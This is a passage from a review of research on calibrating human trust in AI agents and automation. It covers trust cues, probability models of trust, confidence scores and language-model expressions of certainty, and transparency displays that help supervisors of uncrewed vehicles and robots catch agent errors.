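Explanations take attention away from the task, so some designers compress them into symbols. *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (de Visser, Cohen and colleagues, 2014) proposed visual cues that show the risk and uncertainty behind an agent's information, and applied them to software that manages missions for several uncrewed vehicles.

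Chen and colleagues describe the resulting icon, which combines five levels of evidence: known risk, the best current assumption, disagreement about the risk, missing information, and the quality of the evidence. In the clinic, the agent might mark two letters as routine when one clearly describes mild symptoms and the other is half illegible. Such an icon could distinguish them, so the nurse would have a reason to reread only the second.

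Chen and colleagues doubt that people could learn the icon easily. It has too many combinations to remember, and two of them may differ by one small detail. A nurse who confuses "evidence is good" with "evidence is missing" would be worse off than with no icon. The clinic could avoid this by showing a plain warning only when a letter is hard to read, but this would leave out the other four levels.

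### Cues that mislead

An accurate explanation does not guarantee well-calibrated trust, because people also respond to how the explanation looks and to its mere presence. Lee and See cite a 1999 study in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

Liao and Sundar's (2022) model in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* separates an AI system's real attributes, which they base on process, purpose and performance, from the cues that people use to judge them. People may examine a cue carefully, or they may apply a rule of thumb, especially if they lack the knowledge or motivation to examine it. When people use one such rule, the explainability heuristic, they judge a system to be capable because it offers explanations, regardless of their content.

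Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions: the system's creators use it truthfully, it reflects the system's ability, process or intentions, and it leads the intended users to judge these accurately. An attractive screen fails the second condition. Phrases that an agent highlights in a referral letter meet it, but whether they meet the third depends on the reader. A heart nurse can tell that breathlessness when lying flat is a good reason for urgency. A clerk covering for the nurse may notice only that the agent has given some reason, and trust it more.

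Liao and Sundar give the example of an imaginary symptom checker used by patients and their doctors. They expect explanations of a diagnosis to help the doctors judge it, but warn that patients might trust it too much. For patients, they recommend showing the doctors' ratings of earlier diagnoses, because deferring to someone qualified is a sensible rule of thumb. The clinic could similarly show the clerk how often specialists agreed with the agent on letters of the same kind. Liao and Sundar base their predictions on earlier research and advise designers to check them by watching real users.

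They also favour cues that are costly to produce, because a dishonest company would find these harder to fake. This matters most for purpose, since any hospital can declare that it bought an agent to help patients, and a nurse has no easy way to check. A yearly audit of waiting times and refused referrals would cost more and be more convincing.

The three bases may also explain why explanations can raise trust in a system that people should not rely on. Liao and Sundar suggest that openness may improve people's opinion of a system's process or its makers' intentions without changing their opinion of its ability. A clerk might reasonably conclude that the clinic is honest about its agent, but it would be a mistake to accept more of the agent's marks for that reason.

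### Trust as a probability

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, gave the three bases a mathematical form. They assume that a person has several possible models of an agent in mind and considers some likelier than others. The person's trust rises with the probability they assign to the agent meeting a particular standard:

P(success) = sum over all models of P(success if the model is true) × P(the model is true)

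Suppose the nurse thinks there is an even chance that the agent reads attachments. The nurse expects it to mark 95 per cent of letters with attachments correctly if it reads the attachments, and 75 per cent if it does not. The overall expectation is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 85 per cent. When the nurse learns that the agent ignores attachments, the expectation falls to 75 per cent. Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when the expected chance of success equals the agent's real chance, so if the agent does get 75 per cent right, the explanation has corrected the nurse's trust.

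Their model also predicts whether the nurse will accept a mark. Suppose accepting a correct mark earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses 9, and rejecting the mark to read the attachment loses 1. If the nurse thinks the mark is 85 per cent likely to be correct, accepting it has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 × 9, or −0.5, which is better than −1. At 75 per cent the value is −1.5, so the nurse should read the attachment. The two options are equal at 80 per cent. An explanation that lowered the nurse's expectation from 95 to 85 per cent would therefore improve calibration but change no decisions.

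Trust can be appropriate by this definition even when it rests on false beliefs. A nurse who thinks that the agent reads attachments badly, when in fact it cannot open them, might also expect 75 per cent. The mistake would show only when the supplier announced that the agent could now open attachments, which would surprise a nurse who thought it already did.

Zahedi and colleagues link performance to what the agent can do and purpose to its goals. They measure process by how closely the agent's plan matches the plan the person would prefer. This is narrower than Lee and See's definition of process, which covers whether the method suits the situation. An agent that found urgent patients through a pattern no nurse had noticed would score badly on their measure of process, even if the method worked well.

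### Testing whether each statement corrects its own error

The method assumes that information about one basis of trust changes trust on that basis. Zahedi and colleagues tested this assumption with 123 people recruited online, but they used videos of a robot instead of worded explanations. Participants read about a task, rated their trust, watched the robot and rated their trust again. The questionnaire had separate items for performance, process and purpose.

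In the performance condition, the robot either lifted a heavy block or failed to. In the process condition, it put a purple block in a bowl, either taking the one within reach or first clearing red blocks off a buried one. In the purpose condition, it helped either the participant's friend or the friend's rival win a stacking contest.

When the robot failed to lift the block, all three ratings fell, and the performance rating fell most, as the theory predicts. The roundabout method did not lower trust, however. After that video, the performance and purpose ratings rose significantly, and the process rating stayed about the same. When the robot helped the rival, the purpose rating fell more than the others, but none of the drops was statistically significant in a group of 18.

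The video gave people good news about performance along with bad news about process, so we can't tell what effect either would have had alone. The process result may mean that people care little about method once they see a task succeed. Nurses in the clinic would get the same mix of news if they first learned that the agent ignores attachments while watching it mark ten letters correctly. Designers who want people to notice a flaw in a method may need to present it apart from a run of successes, or show a case in which it caused an error.

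The experiment measured whether trust rose or fell, so it doesn't show whether trust came closer to matching what the robot could do. Several other parts of the method have less evidence. Sanneman and Shah proposed their sentences without testing them in an experiment, and Liao and Sundar did the same with their symptom checker. The pairing of each basis with a moment in the clinic's table is also a deduction. Even how people move from information to a judgement is poorly understood, and *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) notes that there has been little theoretical work on how people assess trustworthiness.

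Liao and Sundar recommend testing cues on systems of differing quality. The clinic could give half the nurses a version that catches 95 per cent of urgent patients in scanned letters, and the other half a version that catches 70 per cent. In each half, some nurses would see an accurate statement of their version's catch rate and others would see none. If the statement works, it should widen the gap between how often nurses accept the better version's routine marks and how often they accept the worse version's. If acceptance rises equally for both, the statement has only made the agent more persuasive.

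## Explaining performance: track records, limits and confidence

A designer can explain how well an agent performs by giving its overall success rate, describing the cases in which it fails, or showing a confidence score, which estimates the chance that the current answer is right. Each kind of information corrects a different error in the user's trust.

### What each kind of information can correct

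Suppose an agent tells clerks at a travel company which documents each customer needs, and it is right on 80 questions out of 100. Looking up the official rules always gives the right answer but takes ten minutes per question, so a clerk has time to check only 20 of the agent's answers.

If the clerk expected 95 right answers, the overall rate corrects that expectation. It may also lead the company to allow more time for checking. But the same 80 per cent applies to every answer, so it doesn't help the clerk decide which to check first. On average, 20 answers chosen at random will contain only four of the agent's 20 mistakes.

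A statement of limits helps users find the agent's likely errors. For example, 20 of the questions might concern customers with two passports, and the agent might get ten of these wrong. Confidence scores can narrow the search further. The agent might give 20 answers a confidence of 30 per cent and get six of them right, and give the other 80 a confidence of about 93 per cent and get 74 right.

| What the clerk knows | Answers checked | Mistakes caught | Right answers after checking |
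|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 20 at random | 4 on average | 84 |
| Trouble with two passports | The 20 about two passports | 10 | 90 |
| Accurate confidence scores | The 20 with 30% confidence | 14 | 94 |
| Confidence scores unrelated to accuracy | The 20 with the lowest confidence | 4 on average | 84 |

Confidence scores are useful here only if they differ between right and wrong answers. An agent that gave every answer 80 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would help the clerk no more than the overall rate. If the agent instead gave 99 per cent to the 80 answers and 90 per cent to the other 20, it would be overconfident, but a clerk who had learned that its 90 per cent answers were often wrong could still catch 14 mistakes by checking them.

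### Which success rate to give

A single record can yield several different percentages. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of summarising a record, using data from 60 students who did two jobs at once. They steered a swarm of simulated drones with a joystick and reported any person who appeared in the drones' photographs. A detector sounded an alarm when it found someone. Students could see only one job at a time, so checking the photographs lowered their steering score. Each student did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one.

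One group learned how often the detector was right overall. Another learned its predictive values (the share of alarms that were real and the share of silences that were correct). The remaining students learned its hit rate (the share of threats that set off the alarm) and its correct rejection rate (the share of safe cases in which it stayed silent). The table gives the results for the less reliable detector.

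| Summary | Figures the students received | Silences they left unchecked | Total score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74% | 46.5% | 10.6 |
| Predictive values | 54% of alarms, 92% of silences | 83.9% | 11.0 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% of threats, 69% of safe cases | 37.7% | 9.9 |

Neither trust ratings nor accuracy at spotting people differed clearly between the groups. However, students who knew the predictive values relied on the detector more when it was silent, checking far fewer photographs. Across both detectors, students who received the hit and correct rejection rates had significantly lower total scores than the others.

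A hit rate is hard to use because it applies only when there is a threat, and the user does not yet know whether there is one. To work out how likely a threat is after an alarm, the user also needs to know how common threats are, which the students had to guess. If threats are as rare as the flight faults in the earlier example, most alarms can be false even when the detector has a high hit rate.

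The best policy for students was probably to check none of the detector's silences. A check took time away from steering and could gain at most 5 points if the detector had missed someone, or 0.4 points on average. Du and colleagues instead treat 92 per cent as the ideal share to leave unchecked, because that is how often a silence was correct. This is doubtful, since students could not tell which silences were wrong. The predictive values still helped most, because they brought students closest to checking none.

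### Telling people where the agent fails

Telling people about a limit in advance can keep their trust steady when the automation fails. Researchers tested this with 47 people in a driving simulator. Before the main drive, 23 of them learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the automated car's sensors and make it stop at the roadside. They also experienced such a stop during practice. The other 24 learned only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

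About half of each group then experienced a malfunction. Average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale among the uninformed drivers, and from 5.75 to 5.67 among the informed ones. The uninformed drivers' trust had recovered to 5.55 by the next measurement. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups before the drive, so the warning itself had not noticeably lowered it.

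Only 23 people experienced the malfunction, and the practice stop may have mattered more than the explanation. The experiment measured drivers' trust but not whether they watched the road more closely near white lorries. Steady trust is appropriate if drivers had already allowed for the malfunction, but a driver who ignored the warning would also have steady trust.

*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) combined a statement of limits with confidence markings. Its 130 participants had 18 seconds per round to correct an image classifier's labels on 15 pictures. Participants knew the classifier could recognise only cats and dogs. It made five mistakes in each round, all marked with a yellow border for low confidence. In one group the mistakes were on cats and dogs, and in the other they were on animals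 such as squirrels.

People who saw the mistakes on other animals rated the classifier higher on process, meaning that they found its workings clearer. Their ratings of its performance and purpose were no different, nor was their willingness to rely on it. They corrected mistakes faster but corrected fewer of them. A limit that makes sense to people may therefore improve their understanding without improving their decisions. That understanding was also of little use in this task, since the yellow borders already marked every mistake.

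### Confidence in the case at hand

Live confidence information helped pilots in a demanding task. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the others had a continuously updated display of its current confidence.

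Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) similarly found that people failed at fewer tasks when a robot gave informed assessments of its own ability than when it gave none.

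Confidence scores can also change reliance without improving decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions and could replace any of them with a model's. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, a figure the researchers had confirmed was accurate.

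Participants who did not see the model's confidence scores chose its answer about equally often whatever its confidence. Those who saw the scores chose its answer much more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, even if they had to decide without seeing that answer. Explanations of which features had influenced the model had no such effect. However, the scores did not significantly improve final accuracy.

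This is probably because people and the model struggled with the same cases. Participants were right 65 per cent of the time on their own and the model 75 per cent, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. If the model is 55 per cent confident in an answer and the participant would be right 52 per cent of the time, the score correctly signals doubt, but a participant who responds by relying on their own judgement will be right less often. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy hid marital status, the most informative fact, from the model to give some participants an advantage, but this made no clear difference.

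Confidence scores help the travel company clerk because the official rules are better than the agent's doubtful answers. The pilots could watch how the aircraft responded and try something else. If a person's only alternative is a worse guess, it doesn't help much to know that an answer is doubtful, except perhaps as a reason to ask someone else or postpone the decision.

### Learning to correct misleading scores

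Many AI systems give confidence scores that are too high, and people can learn to allow for this if they see enough results. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI system's judgement of which colour was most common, with a confidence score. Participants decided whether the judgement was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common and the system was right half the time, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant.

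| Confidence scores | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People coped with scores that were too high or too low almost as well as with good ones. Reversed scores were much harder to use, and 44 per cent of the people who saw them never learned to do so well, compared with less than 15 per cent in the other groups.

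Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation that turns the system's stated confidence, c, into the accuracy the person expects, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The term b is the person's general trust in the system, and w is their sensitivity to its scores. Someone with a w of 1 and a b of −1 treats a stated 88 per cent as 73 per cent, and 73 per cent as 50 per cent. After each result, both terms shift in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. Participants began with positive values of both, and expected an accuracy of about 65 per cent when the stated confidence was 50 per cent. To use reversed scores, they had to make w negative. Those who failed ended with a w near zero, and so ignored the scores.

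This is encouraging, but the task was unusually easy to learn from. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect judge could have reached 97 per cent, and participants received feedback after every trial, which chatbot users often do not.

Outside help with calibrating trust can have side effects. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), such help lowered average trust in the accuracy of an underconfident AI system from 4.99 to 4.42, but did not clearly change trust in a well-calibrated one (5.17 and 5.01). An underconfident system is more accurate than its confidence scores suggest, so people who believed those scores needed to trust it more. A warning about the scores may have made them doubt the answers as well.

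### What readers infer from a language model's answer

Chatbots usually don't give a numerical confidence with their answers, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' judgements with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. In the first set of experiments, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

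The models' internal confidence was much more informative than the text. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher internal confidence 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Readers gave the right one the higher estimate only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This overestimation may not apply to everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. Accuracy on the chosen questions was only 50 to 63 per cent, so readers used to more reliable answers would have expected too much. The choice of questions does not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

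A further 179 people saw answers that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers were also less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure".

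Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But when readers had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, matched wording did not make them more accurate. As in the census experiment, they had little knowledge of their own. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's was right 39 per cent of the time.

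### How context changes the meaning of words

No reader in that analysis used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence. Such an assistant might have a different effect, because people interpret an expression of confidence partly by comparing it with the assistant's other writing. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this with a trivia game. Players saw a question and the opening of an AI system's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but not the answer. They could either rely on the system and gain or lose points, or choose to look the answer up later for no points.

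"I'm pretty sure" seems weaker from a system that usually sounds certain. In one experiment, 50 people played with two systems. The first used confident and moderately confident phrases, and the second used moderately confident and doubtful ones. Players relied on the same moderately confident phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the second system.

Players also relied on moderate phrases more often for college mathematics (58.5 per cent of the time) than for law (49.6 per cent). Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by 1.7 points on average, although greetings have nothing to do with accuracy. Players saw only the question and the phrase, so these effects may be smaller when people can read the whole answer.

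These results make it hard to give each phrase a standard meaning. A company could adjust its assistant so that its "I think" answers are right 60 per cent of the time, and users might still take the phrase to mean 50 per cent in one subject and 70 per cent in another. A number is less ambiguous, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may over-trust a precise figure even when a model is well calibrated on average.

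Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't guarantee an accurate one. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model learns how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it. A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal confidence, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites findings that this mismatch persists even with prompts designed to remove it.

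The way a developer asks a model for its confidence also affects the score. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that every model tested gave higher confidence to an answer presented as its own than to one presented as the user's. The extra confidence did not make the scores better calibrated. The paper therefore recommends putting the answer in the user's message before asking the model how likely it is to be right. This change is easy to make, but the paper tested the models' scores, not how readers interpret them.

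### Estimating whether a whole run will succeed

An agent that plans, searches and uses software may take dozens of steps before it delivers a result. Confidence in the last step is a poor guide to whether the whole run succeeded. If each of 20 steps has a 97 per cent chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the result, the run will succeed only 54 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, but an agent may repair a mistake, or an early one may make later ones more likely. Multiplying the confidence scores for each step is therefore unreliable too.

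*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) adds two more difficulties. Tools can fail or return bad data however good the model is, and runs with known outcomes are hard to collect, so there are few examples to learn from.

The method calculates 48 measures from the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text it produced during a run. These include how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, and what it was at the start and end. A simple statistical model combines all or some of these measures into one estimated chance of success. The table compares this estimate with the confidence that agents stated when asked. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate. Separation is the chance that a successful run has a higher score than a failed one.

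| Benchmark | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, new estimate | Separation, stated confidence | Separation, new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 12 points | 7 points | 66% | 75% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 45 points | 10 points | 59% | 71% |
| HLE (very difficult expert questions) | 66 points | 3 points | 61% | 64% |

On the HLE benchmark, the method almost eliminates calibration error, but the estimate distinguishes successful runs from failed ones only slightly better. Giving every run the average success rate would also almost eliminate calibration error. The method therefore mainly corrects the overall level of trust on HLE, while on the other two benchmarks it also gives users a better idea of which results to check.

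The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every developer provides. Most of the eight benchmarks consist of questions with a definite answer, unlike much of what people ask agents to do. An estimate at the end of a run comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or paid a bill. Zhang, Xiong and Wu argue that the same measures could be used on unfinished runs, which would let a person step in earlier.

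### Records from another task or an earlier version

All of this information describes past cases, and the user's next case may be different. A benchmark may contain easier questions than the user's, and a developer may replace the model after the tests. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy note that even an update that makes the system more accurate can lead people to accept and reject advice at the wrong times.

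Suppose an update raises the number of questions the travel company's agent gets right from 80 to 88 out of 100. The agent now gets every question about two passports right, but it gets 12 of the 20 questions about children travelling alone wrong. A clerk who still checks only the answers about two passports will catch no mistakes and finish with 88 right answers, two fewer than before the update.

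Confidence scores can also become unreliable when the model or the subject changes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* limits its conclusions to the model versions and dates it tested, because an update may change both the quality of a model's answers and its calibration. Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, compared agents' stated confidence with another model's ratings of their answers to medical, financial and general questions. Some agents were overconfident and others underconfident, and the pattern changed with the subject, so a correction that works for medical questions may be wrong for financial ones.

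Testing the agent on the user's own cases makes its track record relevant, but a small test gives an imprecise estimate of its success rate. If the agent is right on 16 of 20 cases, its true success rate could plausibly be between 58 and 92 per cent. If it is right on 80 of 100, the range is 71 to 87 per cent. A company with few cases may have to combine results from a large benchmark that only partly fits its work with results from a small test on its own cases.

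Another approach is to build confidence estimates that carry over to new tasks. Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained a general version of their method on several benchmarks, then applied it to GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks not used in training, where it had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared. This suggests that some warning signs are common to different tasks, although low calibration error alone does not show that the method distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

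Users can also relearn what an agent's scores mean, as participants in the dot experiment did within 50 trials, but they need feedback to do so and will make avoidable mistakes in the meantime. A notice that the agent has changed would shorten that period, particularly if it described the new weak points as well as the new success rate. A clerk who knew that the updated agent had trouble with children travelling alone could check those 20 answers and catch all 12 mistakes.

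## Explaining process to people who supervise agents

People who supervise vehicles, robots or planning aids often have to approve or override a plan before anyone can see how it turns out. A track record shows how often the agent's plans are good. To judge a single plan, supervisors also need process information, such as which factors the agent considered, how it weighed them and what outcome it predicts.

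### How a process display exposes a bad plan

In several experiments by researchers at the University of Western Australia, an operator sends one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. Vehicles score higher for arriving sooner, being harder to detect and using less fuel, and each mission weights these criteria differently. Hazards on a vehicle's path change its scores. An automated aid does the calculation and recommends a vehicle.

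Suppose the aid weights arrival time at 20 per cent, and detection and fuel at 40 per cent each. It recommends a drone over a boat because the drone is better on time and fuel, which together count for 60 per cent. An operator who sees only this recommendation must trust it or redo the calculation. A fuller display has a bar for each vehicle's score on each criterion, with a symbol above the bar for every hazard the aid included. The map shows a thunderstorm that will delay the drone by 14 minutes, but there is no storm symbol above the drone's bar for arrival time, so the operator can see that the aid missed the storm. With the delay added, the boat is better on time and detection, which together count for 60 per cent, so the operator should override the aid.

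An error in the calculation does not always make the plan wrong. If the drone had been better on detection and fuel, it would still be the right choice after the delay. The operator therefore has to notice an error and then work out whether it matters.

A display can also show that an agent calculated its plan correctly but from the wrong priorities. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that lists the three constraints behind its plan. The operator knows from intelligence reports that one constraint is unimportant, and tells the agent to ignore it. Without the list, the operator might not realise that a better plan exists.

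In both examples, the operator compares the agent's reasons with information from another source, either the map or the intelligence reports. If the map got its weather data from the same faulty source as the aid, the storm would be missing from both, and comparing them would not reveal the error, as happened on the Royal Majesty.

### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016) ran an influential test of the situation awareness-based transparency model, which sorts information about an agent into its plans, reasons and predictions. College students defended a military base with several kinds of uncrewed vehicle, choosing between plans that a simulated agent proposed. The display showed the basic plan alone, the plan with reasons, or the plan with reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, students were best at accepting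 right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had the fullest display. They also trusted the agent more, without taking longer to respond or reporting more workload.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar task and again found better performance and calibration with fuller displays. Workload did not rise significantly, but participants took longer to respond. It is hard to tell which information helped, because the 2020 paper describes a basic display without reasons, while what seems to be an earlier account of the same experiment, by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, lists reasons in all three conditions.

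*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), a later study at the University of Western Australia, looked separately at right and wrong advice. In it, 131 students each completed 200 search missions with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. The display showed how the aid weighted the criteria in every mission, and added the bars and hazard symbols in half of them.

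With the fuller display, students accepted more of the right advice, made correct decisions faster, and reported less workload and more trust. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though they could now see the aid's mistakes on the screen. Confidence labels had no overall benefit. When the aid was only "somewhat" confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice.

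Students' ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, rose entirely because they accepted more right advice. For example, if someone accepts 90 per cent of right advice instead of 80 per cent, and still accepts 40 per cent of wrong advice, their d′ rises from 1.09 to 1.53. Tatasciore and colleagues also report a stronger bias towards agreeing with the aid. Their measure of bias rises whenever people accept more right advice and the same amount of wrong advice, so the stronger bias does not mean that students followed more bad plans. However, they cite a 2021 experiment in which Bhaskara and colleagues found that a more transparent display led people to accept more wrong advice.

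*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), also from the University of Western Australia, tested whether prompting people to look harder stops them overlooking errors on a display. It compared low and high transparency, and gave some participants feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. Higher transparency improved decision accuracy, speed, workload, trust and usability. The feedback did not improve accuracy or make the fuller display more useful.

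By contrast, Okamura's cues changed what people chose, perhaps because they pointed to a specific alternative, such as inspecting the road by hand. An instruction to check carefully leaves the operator to find the error, so it may not help someone who is already checking but cannot work out what is wrong.

### Reliable agents and rare errors

The agent's reliability affects whether people use process information. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people 120 search missions with an aid that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable. One display showed the aid's final scores for each vehicle. The other also showed which hazards the aid had included and how much each had changed a score.

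When people saw only the final scores, they used less of the correct advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one. Explaining how the aid reached its scores removed this difference. People also followed more of the wrong advice when it came from the more reliable aid, and seeing this explanation did not reduce that tendency.

Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the reliable aid less. If so, a process display may do least to prevent errors when the aid is rarely wrong. They also scored people unusually strictly, giving credit for accepting correct advice only if the person also recognised whether the aid's information was accurate. Part of the improvement may therefore be in understanding the aid rather than in choosing vehicles.

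### Reasons that help and details that confuse

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measured complacency by how often people accepted an agent's wrong suggestions. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while doing other tasks, and an agent called RoboLeader sometimes suggested a change of route. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the suggestion, the reason and how old the information was, such as one hour.

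In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Those who saw the reason for the agent's suggestion were less complacent (they accepted fewer of its bad suggestions) and chose better routes than those who saw only the suggestion, and they did not report more workload. Adding the age of the information removed this benefit. The groups that saw no reason, or saw both the reason and the age of the information, were more complacent and also reported more trust in the agent than the group that saw the reason alone.

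The age of a report matters to a decision, but participants had no clear way to use it. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or thickened. An estimate of the chance that fog would still be there when the convoy arrived would have been easier to use.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. This time, Wright and colleagues found that access to the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency. Participants may have needed those reasons less because they could compare the routes themselves.

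Differences between people mattered more in this experiment. Participants who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency outperformed high scorers when the agent gave reasons, but the two groups were equally complacent when it gave none. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues take this to suggest that the reasons harmed people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone. But high scorers monitored better in the 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, so designers have little basis for using such a questionnaire to decide who should see an agent's reasons.

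### A robot with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports the clearest gain in rejecting bad advice. It analysed data from 140 of the 160 people recruited online. Each person searched eight buildings in a simulated town, on three missions, with a robot that scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous. Putting on and taking off protective gear took about 30 seconds each time. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died and had to restart the mission.

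The robot chose its recommendations using a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making decisions without seeing the whole situation. It estimated the probability of each possible danger from its sensor readings, predicted the outcome of each recommendation, and picked the one with the highest expected reward, which depended on its partner's health and the time taken. Software can turn each part of this model into a sentence, so nobody has to write a separate explanation for each building.

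Wang and colleagues compared two such explanations with no explanation. One gave the robot's confidence in its recommendation. The other listed what the robot's chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected, which is process information. Three of the robot's six versions were always right. The other three had a camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. The table shows the results for the faulty robots.

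| Measure | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

The share of recommendations that people followed did not differ significantly, but people with explanations chose much better which ones to follow. The paper gives the robot's error rate as 16.7 per cent. If that rate held for all the decisions, the table implies the following acceptance rates:

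| Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |
| Sensor readings | 91% | 34% |

These estimates are rough because restarted missions may have changed how often people received a wrong recommendation. Still, both explanations seem to have reduced over-reliance and under-reliance together, unlike the fuller displays in the search task.

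The robot's errors were probably easier to spot. If the camera detected no gunmen but the microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation, a participant could see the conflict without arithmetic. The robot's confidence was also lower when its sensors disagreed. Participants had no other task, and taking half a minute to put on gear was a minor delay compared with starting again.

With explanations, trust ratings distinguished less between good and bad robots, even though people's decisions improved. Without explanations, people rated the perfect robot 2.08 points above the faulty one. The gap fell to 0.50 points with sensor readings and 0.03 with confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. A faulty robot is indeed a better partner if it gives people enough information to catch its mistakes.

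People who saw only the robot's confidence also rated their understanding of its decision-making at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 without an explanation, even though a confidence score doesn't show how the robot decides. The score can help someone choose whether to put on protective gear, but only the sensor readings could help them discover that the camera needs repair.

### Workload, time and awareness

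More information takes longer to read, but it can also save operators from working things out for themselves. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, and only two found that transparency increased workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, people rated the task as more physically demanding, possibly because they had more text to read. Several experiments found that workload fell.

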